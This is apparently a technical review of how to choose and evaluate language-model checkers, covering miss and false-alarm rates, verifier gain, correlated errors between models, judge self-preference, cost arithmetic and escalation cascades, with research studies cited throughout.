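Step 4 is wrong. The rule in step 3 works because 3 is prime, but 4 is not. The number 6 is a counterexample, because 36 is divisible by 12 but 6 is not divisible by 4. The right answer is 6.

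Nothing in the solution conflicts with the problem statement, so a checker that looks only for contradictions will pass all five steps. A stricter checker that flags anything the problem doesn't state will flag step 4, but also step 3, which is valid. Telling the two steps apart requires knowing the rule about primes or thinking to test a number like 6, and a low hallucination rate doesn't give a checker either ability. General-purpose models seem better at this kind of check, given gpt-6-sol's lead over the decision models on logical errors.

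### Checking without a strong reasoner

If the builder has a reference answer, even a weak checker can detect a clear mismatch, such as 12 instead of 6. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers on about 4,000 hard science and mathematics questions with reference answers. A checker with half a billion parameters, trained for this task, gave the right verdict 88.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for Qwen2.5-32B, a general model 64 times its size. The trained checkers were more likely to reject correct answers in unfamiliar wording. The test also allowed only eight tokens per verdict, which left no room for reasoning, and several reasoning models gave no valid verdict.

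A faulty proof can still end in the right number, so comparing it with a reference answer won't reveal the fault. A builder can instead use a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. But a language model must first translate each step into Lean's language, and it may repair an error as it translates. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 valid steps from ProcessBench solutions and had a language model break each one with a small change. If a program could then prove the translation of a broken step, the translator had silently corrected it.

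In one example, an incorrect step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and gets 51 instead of 45. The specialised translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

All four specialised translators in the study often silently corrected errors. Goedel, which handled valid steps best, did so most on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so much less often. They are far larger, but Cornish and colleagues suspect the difference comes from training, because the specialised models learned to produce provable statements. A checker that uses a proof assistant therefore still needs a capable model to translate errors faithfully.

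### Difficulty, generator strength and checker strength

When a checker has no reference answer or proof assistant, how well it performs also depends on the problem and on the model that generated the solution. *Variation in Verification* separated these effects by having 15 models, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, check one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic.

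The checkers raised more false alarms on harder problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong. Mistakes in the checker's own solution appeared in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems. The share of wrong solutions the checkers caught showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Checkers missed more errors when the generator was stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Every generator worked on the same set of problems, so the drop isn't simply due to strong models failing only on the hardest ones. Weak generators made visible slips, such as contradicting themselves. Strong generators would overlook a case early on and then build a consistent argument on the mistake, much like step 4 above. A checker that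 used to work may therefore stop working when a builder upgrades the generator.

The paper measured a checker's strength by how often it could solve the problems itself. Stronger checkers had higher balanced accuracy overall, but the benefit varied with difficulty.

| Problems | Average success rate of the 15 models | Effect of a stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Small; in mathematics, balanced accuracy levels off near 65% |
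| Medium | 40–50% | Steady improvement |
| Easy | 80–90% | Improvement, and a steep rise among the very best checkers |

The small Qwen2.5-7B filtered out wrong solutions nearly as well as GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the generator was strong. But in those cases, filtering with either model raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 percentage points, so the small model came close only because GPT-4o helped little. GPT-4o is also no longer a strong model, and a leading model of late 2026 might well do better on the hard problems.

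A strong checker also closed much of the accuracy gap between two generators. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of both, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Better generators make more convincing mistakes

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations from better generators help a checker more. Three small models read the explanations and judged whether the answers were right. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy and hard to judge without the explanation, so a judge that accepts every answer does no better than chance.

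Seven generators answered questions from five benchmarks in mathematics and general knowledge. The most accurate generators tended to have the lowest scores, while OLMo2-7B, one of the weakest, often had the highest. This was mainly because the judges more often accepted the stronger models' wrong answers as correct. They recognised right answers about equally well whichever model wrote them.

Training had a similar effect within a single model. Zhu and colleagues tested versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3.1 from successive stages of its training on the same benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics problems. On those problems, they measured how often the explanation let a judge catch a wrong answer it had accepted before seeing the explanation. Judges caught 71.7% of these errors after the model had learned from example answers, but 60.2% after a further stage that trained it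 towards preferred responses. Preference training may make all explanations more fluent, including bad ones.

The explanations didn't help people either. In one study, 19 undergraduates were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Neither rewriting the explanations in a clearer style nor making the model's less confident answers sound uncertain reliably helped the judges. Giving them new information did help. For mathematics, another model compared the solution with several alternative attempts and marked where they differed. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. The second method works by adding a stronger checker, which gives some support to using one.

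The judges in these experiments were small and had to answer without reasoning, so stronger ones might be harder to fool. Each model's wrong answers also came from different questions, which the scoring only partly corrects for. But *Variation in Verification*, which held the problems fixed, found the same pattern.

### Questioning the generator

A checker can ask questions about an explanation as well as read it. In *Trust but Verify*, the generator breaks its argument into three to five claims, and the checker accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The builder treats an answer as reliable if the checker accepts it and the generator never changed it during the exchange.

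The paper warns about checkers that ask questions but accept any confident reply. In the divisibility problem, such a checker might ask why 4 divides n and accept the generator's reply that the argument is the same as for 3.

The paper gives Gemini Flash-Lite as an example of this fault. It averaged 1.9 rounds of questioning, compared with 14.3 for GPT-5.5-pro. But the results don't fit that description well. The table shows counts calculated from the published percentages for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. "Held back" means the checker did not accept the answer unchanged.

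| Generator | Checker | Questions | Wrong answers held back | Right answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash-Lite | All 198 | 8 of 11 | 78 of 187 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro | All 198 | 10 of 14 | 40 of 184 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Chemistry (93) | 36 of 36 | 42 of 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Physics (86) | 3 of 4 | 23 of 82 |

Flash-Lite held back about the same share of wrong answers as GPT-5.5-pro, but almost twice as many right ones. The comparison of right answers is unfair to Flash-Lite because the GPT-5.5-pro version allowed up to six attempts per question, which gave right answers more chances to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a clearer example of a model accepting answers too easily. When it played both roles in a single response, it accepted its own answer every time until the researchers required it to make at least one challenge.

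The paper bases its distinction between chemistry and physics on the last two rows. It argues that many chemistry errors are slips in a chain of steps, such as a wrong sign or a wrong ratio of reagents. A small checker can find these by asking how each step follows from the last. Physics errors more often come from the generator's confident false beliefs, which a checker can question only if it knows the subject.

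It is plausible that physics errors are harder to catch, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.4 made only four mistakes on the physics questions, too few to show this. In chemistry, GPT-5.4-mini let no errors through, but it accepted only 15 of the 93 answers, and a checker that rejects that many would catch most errors of any kind.

The checker's lack of knowledge did more visible harm on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the generator and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the checker, 15.2% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 22.3% of the rest, so acceptance was a slight sign that an answer was wrong. The paper suggests that Haiku challenged claims it half recognised and accepted those it could not assess. With GPT-5.5 as the generator and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, compared with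 31.0% of the rest. These two models were stronger and came from different companies, so either difference could explain the improvement.

### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine tasks to study the effect of model family. The tasks were two kinds of logic puzzle, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems and four tests of knowledge. The models solved the problems and judged their own and each other's solutions.

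The study's main measure, verifier gain, is how much a checker would improve a generator that keeps trying until the checker accepts a solution. With enough attempts, the share of correct final answers approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Verifier gain is that share minus the generator's accuracy without a checker. If the generator is right in a share s of its attempts, and the checker has a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, then

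gain = s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)m] − s.

Suppose a generator is right 95% of the time. A checker that accepts everything gives the right verdict 95% of the time, but its verifier gain is zero. A checker that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones gives the right verdict only 89% of the time, but it raises the share of correct answers to 98.3%, a gain of 3.3 points. Verifier gain therefore measures a benefit that plain accuracy misses. It doesn't account for the extra attempts, which a builder would have to weigh separately. When Lu and colleagues ran the full procedure on 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted the real improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

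Gains from checking were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, somewhat larger when it checked those of another model in its family, such as Qwen3, and largest when it checked those of a different family. The strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, gained almost nothing from checking themselves, probably because they had already done much of that checking while solving the problems. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

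Among 108 pairs of models from different families, checkers also missed more errors when the generator's solutions more closely resembled their own, and the gains from checking were smaller. The researchers measured similarity by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

Post-training, the later stage that includes reasoning training, made the Qwen models miss more of their own errors and gain less from checking themselves. But it also made them more useful for checking models from other families.

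Gains also varied by task and were largest on logic puzzles and mathematics. A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as stating it.

### Difference or weakness?

These results suggest another reason a weaker checker sometimes helps. It may catch errors because it makes different mistakes from the generator, even if it hallucinates just as much. When Zieminski advised readers to check GPT-5.5's drafts with Claude Opus 4.7, it may have worked partly because a different company had trained Opus. A builder could test this by trying a third company's model that is about as strong as Opus but hallucinates more.

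Lu and colleagues found that among checkers from other model families, better problem solvers generally brought larger gains. On this evidence, the best choice for a reasoning task is a strong model from another family.

The benefit of using a checker from a different model family is probably smaller than the averages suggest, partly because strong models in this study usually checked weaker generators when they checked other families, which left more room for improvement. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking its own work, but it could add up to 50 points to a generator that is right half the time.

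Strong models make errors that are harder to catch, so when a strong model checks its own work, some of its extra misses may have nothing to do with favouring its own style. A fairer test would keep the generator fixed and compare two equally capable checkers, one from the generator's family and one from another.

*Trust but Verify* gives evidence that a checker from the same family can work well. Of all its pairs on the graduate science questions, GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini had the largest gap in accuracy between accepted answers and the rest, at 34.8 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 13.6 points when it checked itself and 29.1 points when Haiku checked it under a prompt that also required at least one challenge. A separate, weaker model from the same company did better than the generator checking its own work, but only where the questions were not too hard for the weaker model.

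### Models share many of their mistakes

How much a checker from a different family helps depends on how much its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

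After adjustment for accuracy and other traits, models from the same company agreed on their errors only modestly more often, by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 points on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. So as models improve, switching to another company's model may add less independence than it used to.

Models with different brand names may not be different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

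Kim and colleagues also simulated a judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct, and it overrated models from its own company most. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A real judge reads the whole answer and might detect a mistake it would have made itself, so the simulation may overstate the problem.

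Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar overlap in errors between current checkers that work very differently. They compared the decision models Jev and Decider with three cheap general-purpose models on 5,003 judgments that people also made, such as whether a chemistry answer mentions a required point or how good an essay is. The general-purpose models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of Decider's. The figures would have been about 50% and 48% if the models' errors were independent.

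More expensive models from the same three companies repeated these errors. As a result, passing uncertain items from a decision model to a general-purpose one saved money but added little accuracy. The best cascade scored only 2.7 points higher than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set its thresholds.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because the models may share a stricter standard than the people who supplied the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch count a verdict as wrong if it differs from the human label, and on most of the graded scales the models gave lower marks than people did. Either way, agreement between two checkers gives a builder weaker confirmation than it seems to, even if one is a classifier and the other writes out its reasoning.

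### Do judges favour their own family?

Many researchers worry about self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output or that of models in its family. Tamber and colleagues saw little sign of it in their tests on summaries. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that seems to show the opposite.

Nine models answered questions about where objects are in photographs, such as whether there are kittens to the right of the bread. A judge then compared each model's reasoning with a list of the objects and their positions. The main measure was the share of correct answers with poorly grounded reasoning, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the nine models and also the original judge, so the researchers repeated the judging with GPT-5.6. By the published rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked sixth when it was the judge and fourth when GPT-5.6 was.

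| Model | Poorly grounded, Claude judge | Poorly grounded, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 19.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 22.2% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 26.4% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.0% | 54.6% |

The Claude judge therefore ranked the Claude model two places lower than the GPT judge did, but only because the GPT judge was much harsher on the two ordinary Qwen models. The GPT judge also ranked GPT-5.4 first, while the Claude judge ranked it third, which is a possible sign of self-preference in the GPT judge. However, the two models that the Claude judge ranked above GPT-5.4 were trained on reasoning written by Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Claude judge may have favored that style.

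It is hard to tell from human ratings which judge was right. Six people rated 198 of the responses, and their scores for how well the reasoning was grounded correlated at only 0.44 with one another. The Claude judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.49.

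## How can a team choose a checker for its own task?

To choose a checker, a team needs to estimate how often its generator makes errors and how much harm a missed error or a false alarm would do. Leaderboards aren't enough to choose by, because they include neither. With these estimates and each candidate's miss and false-alarm rates, the team can choose mostly by arithmetic.

### What a miss costs

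Two checkers tied on source checks in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Checker A, Perplexity's Decider, had a miss rate of 31.5% and a false alarm rate of 3.2%. Checker B, gpt-6-sol, had a miss rate of 5.9% and a false alarm rate of 28.8%. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and both checkers keep those rates.

| Checker | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31.5 | 28.8 |
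| B | 5.9 | 259.2 |

Switching from A to B avoids 25.6 misses but adds 230.4 false alarms, or nine for every miss avoided. B is therefore the better choice only if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. That is likely for drug doses and unlikely for film recommendations.

The same reasoning works for any two checkers. If a share p of the claims is unsupported, and a checker has a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, its mistakes cost on average

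p × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

per claim. If B misses less than A but raises more false alarms, B is cheaper when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > [(1 − p) / p] × [(f of B − f of A) / (m of A − m of B)].

Here the last fraction is 25.6 / 25.6, or 1, because the two checkers tie on balanced accuracy. The threshold is then the number of sound claims for each unsupported one. It is 9 if 10% of claims are unsupported and 99 if 1% are. If half are unsupported, the threshold falls to 1, because A has 157.5 misses and 16 false alarms while B has 29.5 misses and 144 false alarms, a difference of 128 in each.

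About 35% of the items in Liu and colleagues' source test were unsupported, so the threshold there is 1.8. For a team whose generator is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold is 49, so a checker that looks sensible on the benchmark could be a poor choice in use.

A third model in that test, Jev, falls between A and B, with 20.6% misses and 14.4% false alarms. On these figures, it is never the best of the three on errors alone, however heavily a team weighs misses against false alarms, though the gap is tiny. A team might still choose Jev if staff time is limited. Per 1,000 claims, A flags about 97, Jev 209 and B 353, so a team that can review only 250 could use Jev but not B.

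A model's price often matters less than the cost of handling its mistakes. B cost about $4.10 per 1,000 source checks and A about 3 cents. If a person paid $30 an hour spends a minute on each false alarm, B's additional false alarms cost $115. If a false alarm only makes the generator try again, the model's price matters more, but the team should also count the sound answers that bad feedback makes worse.

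A team can use the same method to decide whether to use a checker at all. *DATUM* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning with language models, measures losses in manual reviews. Each flagged answer takes one review, and the paper varies how much a missed error counts, from 1 review to 200. The table applies this measure to A and B, assuming that 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, that a miss counts as L reviews, and that human reviewers make no mistakes.

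| Policy | Total cost in reviews | Cheapest when a miss costs |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 100L | under 1.4 reviews |
| Use A, review its flags | 97.3 + 31.5L | 1.4 to 10 reviews |
| Use B, review its flags | 353.3 + 5.9L | 10 to 110 reviews |
| Review everything by hand | 1,000 | over 110 reviews |

The threshold between A and B is now 10 instead of 9 because reviewers must also look at the additional errors that B catches.

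### Which errors to test on

A checker's error rates can vary widely from one task to another. Jev missed 49% of the contradictions in one of Liu and colleagues' datasets and 81% in another. When it checked whether responses followed instructions, it wrongly flagged 56% of the good ones. A team therefore needs to test candidate checkers on its own material.

The kind of check can help a team narrow its list of candidates. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on several kinds of judgment. Jev scored within about two points of Astra when the judge could read the verdict directly from the text, as in checking an answer against supplied evidence. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where the judge had to work out the verdict. A team with the first kind of check can reasonably start with cheap candidates.

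The wrong answers in the test set should resemble the generator's real errors. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) shows how much this can matter for checkers that watch videos. For each of 400 videos, the checker had to choose between a true statement and a false one. In one example, some jars are partly hidden when a cell phone first appears. One kind of false statement denied the event, such as by claiming that the phone never appears. The other kind kept the event but changed a detail, such as by claiming that the jars are fully visible.

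The researchers used four open models, each with and without written reasoning, for a total of eight candidates. They picked the candidate that did best on some of the videos and measured its accuracy on the rest, where guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of false statement used to choose | Usual choice | Accuracy on denials | Accuracy on changed details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | InternVL3.5-38B, no reasoning | 81.9% | 54.1% |
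| Changed details | Qwen3-VL-32B, usually no reasoning | 55.8% | 63.0% |

Choosing a checker by its accuracy on denials lowered accuracy on changed details by 8.9 points (95% interval 2.5 to 15.3). The drop was not statistically significant when the researchers chose among only the four candidates that reasoned. Choosing this way would be a poor fit for the generator studied, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because in a set of 100 of its wrong answers, 73 got a detail wrong and only 3 denied the event. When a checker picked the best of five answers from this generator, the share of right answers rose from 44% to about 53% with Qwen as the checker and 48% with InternVL.

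InternVL's good results on denials depended only partly on the evidence. In a related test, its accuracy on denials fell only from 86.5% to 74.6% when the researchers removed the video. A team checking text can run the same control by removing the source. If a checker still scores well without it, the test probably contains clues that real errors won't have, or the checker is answering from memory.

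Weng and Huang also used pairs of videos that began and ended alike but had opposite correct answers. Without reasoning, all four models were right on about half of the individual videos, but they got both videos in a pair right only 2% to 9% of the time, because they usually gave the same answer to both. With written reasoning, three of the models got 70% to 100% of the pairs right. For text, a team could show a checker the same claim with two versions of a source, only one of which supports it. A checker that relies on memory will tend to give the same verdict both times.

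The team should also collect errors in a way that doesn't favour an existing checker. If all the examples are answers that the current checker flagged, its miss rate will look like zero. Reading a random sample of answers avoids this, but it is slow. If 5% of answers are faulty, someone must read about 2,000 to find 100 errors. Adding errors to correct answers is faster, but the errors need to resemble real mistakes. Some of the wrong answers should also be well written. Li and colleagues found that when the worse of two answers was the more elaborate one, Jev's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by less than two points.

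### How many examples a test needs

When errors are rare, overall accuracy barely measures how many of them a checker misses. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could find faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark of paired sentences. Only 5.5% of the items were faulty. A panel of models was 94.9% accurate but found only 11% of the faulty items, while a single human judge was 86.9% accurate and found 47%.

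A team needs enough errors to measure how often a checker misses them, and enough correct answers to measure how often it raises false alarms. If a checker misses 30 of 100 errors, the 95% margin of error is about ±9 points (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09). At the same miss rate, the margin would be about 18 points with 25 errors and about 4.5 with 400. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives a similar margin of about 10 points for 100 items. That margin was small enough to distinguish error rates of 53% and 99%, but most shortlisted checkers will have much closer error rates.

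The usual formula is unreliable when the miss rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a checker catches all 30 errors in a test, the formula gives a miss rate of 0% with no margin of error, although a checker that misses nearly 10% of errors would also catch all 30 about one time in 20. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, has the same problem, since resampling 30 catches always produces 30 catches. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's free software selects a suitable method automatically and does not report statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

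A small test is more informative if every candidate checks the same items. Suppose one checker misses 30 of 100 errors and another misses 20. If they checked different errors, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points and could easily be due to chance. If they checked the same errors and 18 were missed by both, the margin would be about 7 points. Checkers often make the same mistakes, so using the same items can make the comparison much more precise.

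A team can't tell how well its checker works from the examples it used to improve the prompt or set a threshold. Arawjo points out that systems for building judges rarely keep tuning examples and test examples separate.

Once a team knows a checker's error rates, it can also estimate how often its generator is wrong without labelling more output:

share of errors = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f).

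Checker B flags 35.3% of the 1,000 claims in the example, and from that the formula correctly gives an error rate of 10%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled set to estimate a judge's two error rates separately, then uses the same relation to convert a limit on real failures into a limit on the failures the judge reports. When false alarms outnumber errors, the estimate is sensitive to small mistakes in the false-alarm rate. If the team's figure for B's false-alarm rate were off by three percentage points, the formula could give anything from about 6% to 14%.

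### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

A team doesn't have to use one checker for everything. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, studied a policy with two thresholds:

1. A cheap checker gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be right.
2. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold.
3. It rejects answers that score below the lower threshold.
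4. It sends the rest to a stronger check, such as a better model or a person, and follows that verdict.

A team can calculate the thresholds from its costs. If the score w is an accurate probability, accepting an answer has an expected cost of (1 − w) × (cost of a miss), and rejecting it has an expected cost of w × (cost of a false alarm). Suppose the stronger check has a fixed cost of 1, a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 4. Accepting then costs less than checking further when w is above 0.95, and rejecting costs less when w is below 0.25. If the stronger check cost 4 or more, it would never be worth using.

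For this to save money, the scores must be calibrated, so that about 90% of answers scoring 0.9 are right. They must also often be close to 0 or 1. A checker that gives every answer the same score, equal to the share of answers that are right, is calibrated but would not help the team decide which answers need a second look. Reasoning before the verdict pushes scores towards 0 and 1 even when the verdict is wrong, which is one argument for averaging them with scores from a run without reasoning.

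Scores are rarely perfectly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues wrote an algorithm that keeps adjusting both thresholds. The team sets a target for each error rate, and the algorithm moves the thresholds whenever the stronger check reveals a mistake or confirms a verdict. It also sends a small random share of the high-confidence cases to the stronger check. Without those audits, the system could accept nearly everything without its mistakes being detected.

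The method was tested on small Sudoku puzzles. A language model proposed one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit could make the puzzle unsolvable.

| Policy | Strong checks per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check every time | 5.32 | 44.2% |
| Two thresholds, 1% error target | 2.87 | 43.1% |
| Two thresholds, 5% error target | 2.06 | 42.1% |
| Two thresholds, 10% error target | 1.24 | 39.0% |
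| Cheap check only | 0 | 33.6% |

With a 1% target for both misses and false alarms, the policy solved almost as many puzzles with 46% fewer strong checks. The savings were smaller on the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the weaker check's scores were less decisive. The policy solved 60% of those problems with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 per problem when it used the strong check every time.

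These tests treat the stronger check as always right, but a stronger language model can be wrong, and it often repeats the cheap model's mistakes. This helps explain why the cascades that Rao and Callison-Burch tested saved money but added little accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested a simpler policy that accepts Jev's verdict, favourable or not, if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise asks GPT-6 Astra. They wanted to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 for everything. In simulations, trying several thresholds on about 100 labelled examples and taking the cheapest that stayed within two points led to a larger loss on new items 40% to 50% of the time. When Li and colleagues also required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within two points, the risk fell to about 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of task reduced it below 1%.

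They then tried the stricter rule live on 570 new pairs of answers to hard questions, most of which had objectively correct answers. Jev alone was right on 76.1% and GPT-6 on 90.2%. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. The method protected accuracy when the cheap checker was weak, but lost most of the saving. On questions about formatting rules, Jev's confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

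A team without a scoring model can use the generator's consistency as the first check. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question, accepted the answers if they agreed closely and flagged them if they differed widely. In between, they compared the answers with ten from a second model. This kept 95% of the benefit of always using the second model, with 13.5% to 28% fewer calls to it. Even a weaker second model helped, perhaps because it made different mistakes. However, all the models tested were from 2024 or earlier.

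### Splitting a check into single criteria

A team can ask the checker about one claim or requirement at a time instead of asking whether a whole answer is sound. A summary that says Zac Goldsmith will face the former mayor Sadiq Khan in the 2016 election makes at least three claims: that Khan is the opponent, that he is a former mayor, and that the election is in 2016. Separate verdicts show which part is wrong and let the team set a different rule for true additions such as the date.

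Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one creates more chances for false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 3.2% of sound claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 28% of sound ten-claim answers. With a false-alarm rate of 28.8% per claim, the figure is 97%. A strict checker that is tolerable for whole answers may therefore be useless for single claims unless the team raises the threshold for flagging them.

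Splitting also doesn't help every model. In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) had models judge legal work against 2,348 criteria, either one at a time or with all of a task's criteria in one request. They used Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts as the standard, so a miss here means passing a criterion that Opus marked as failed.

| Checker | Misses, one criterion at a time | Misses, all at once |
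|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, checklist prompt | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |

DeepSeek missed less when it judged one criterion at a time, but Haiku missed more. Judging all the criteria at once cost about a tenth as much as judging them separately. The checklist prompt told DeepSeek to break each criterion into parts and be cautious if the answer was unclear. Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates in the first round of AA-Omniscience, but a team that picked it for that reason would have had a very lenient legal checker. Opus is a fallible standard, and it agreed with GPT-5.5 on only 95.7% of the criteria.

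The wording of the criteria can matter as much as their number. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that checks whether an AI agent completed a task on the web. Early versions added requirements the user had never stated and penalized one mistake several times because the criteria overlapped. The researchers fixed this partly by having the model write the criteria before it saw the agent's work. They estimate that better criteria accounted for roughly half of the system's improvement in agreement with people.

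The results also show that a stronger model isn't always enough. In an older checker called WebVoyager, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut the miss rate from 45% to 10% but raised the false alarm rate from 24% to 44%. The new system, also using GPT-5.2, had a 1% miss rate and a 32% false alarm rate on the same 140 runs, but its designers had used those runs to develop it. On 106 other runs, labelled by outside annotators, its miss rate was 8%, which is probably a better guide to how it would do elsewhere.

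### Using exact tools first

Some parts of a check don't need a language model's judgment. A program can look up whether a cited law exists, search a source for a quotation, count the words in a response, redo a sum or run tests on code. A proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. These tools give the same result every time and don't invent evidence, so it makes sense to use them wherever they apply.

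Each tool checks only a narrow property, as Kiyani and colleagues note about running code. Code can pass its tests and still fail on an input that nobody tested. A lookup can confirm that a law exists but not that it supports the argument, and a proof assistant can approve a formal translation that corrected a mistake in the original without flagging it. A model often has to prepare the tool's input, and it can make mistakes. Li and colleagues asked Jev to extract the chosen option from 150 multiple-choice replies so that a program could compare it with the right answer. The program's verdicts matched the human labels 86.0% of the time, compared with 91.3% when Jev judged the replies directly, though the difference could be due to chance.

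Exact tools also change which language model is best for the rest of the check. Suppose a citation lookup removes 40 of the 100 unsupported claims in the example at the start and none of the 900 sound ones. That leaves 15 sound claims for every unsupported one, so the stricter checker B is worth using only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, up from nine times. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch than those the lookup removed, so the team should measure its candidates again on the remaining claims.
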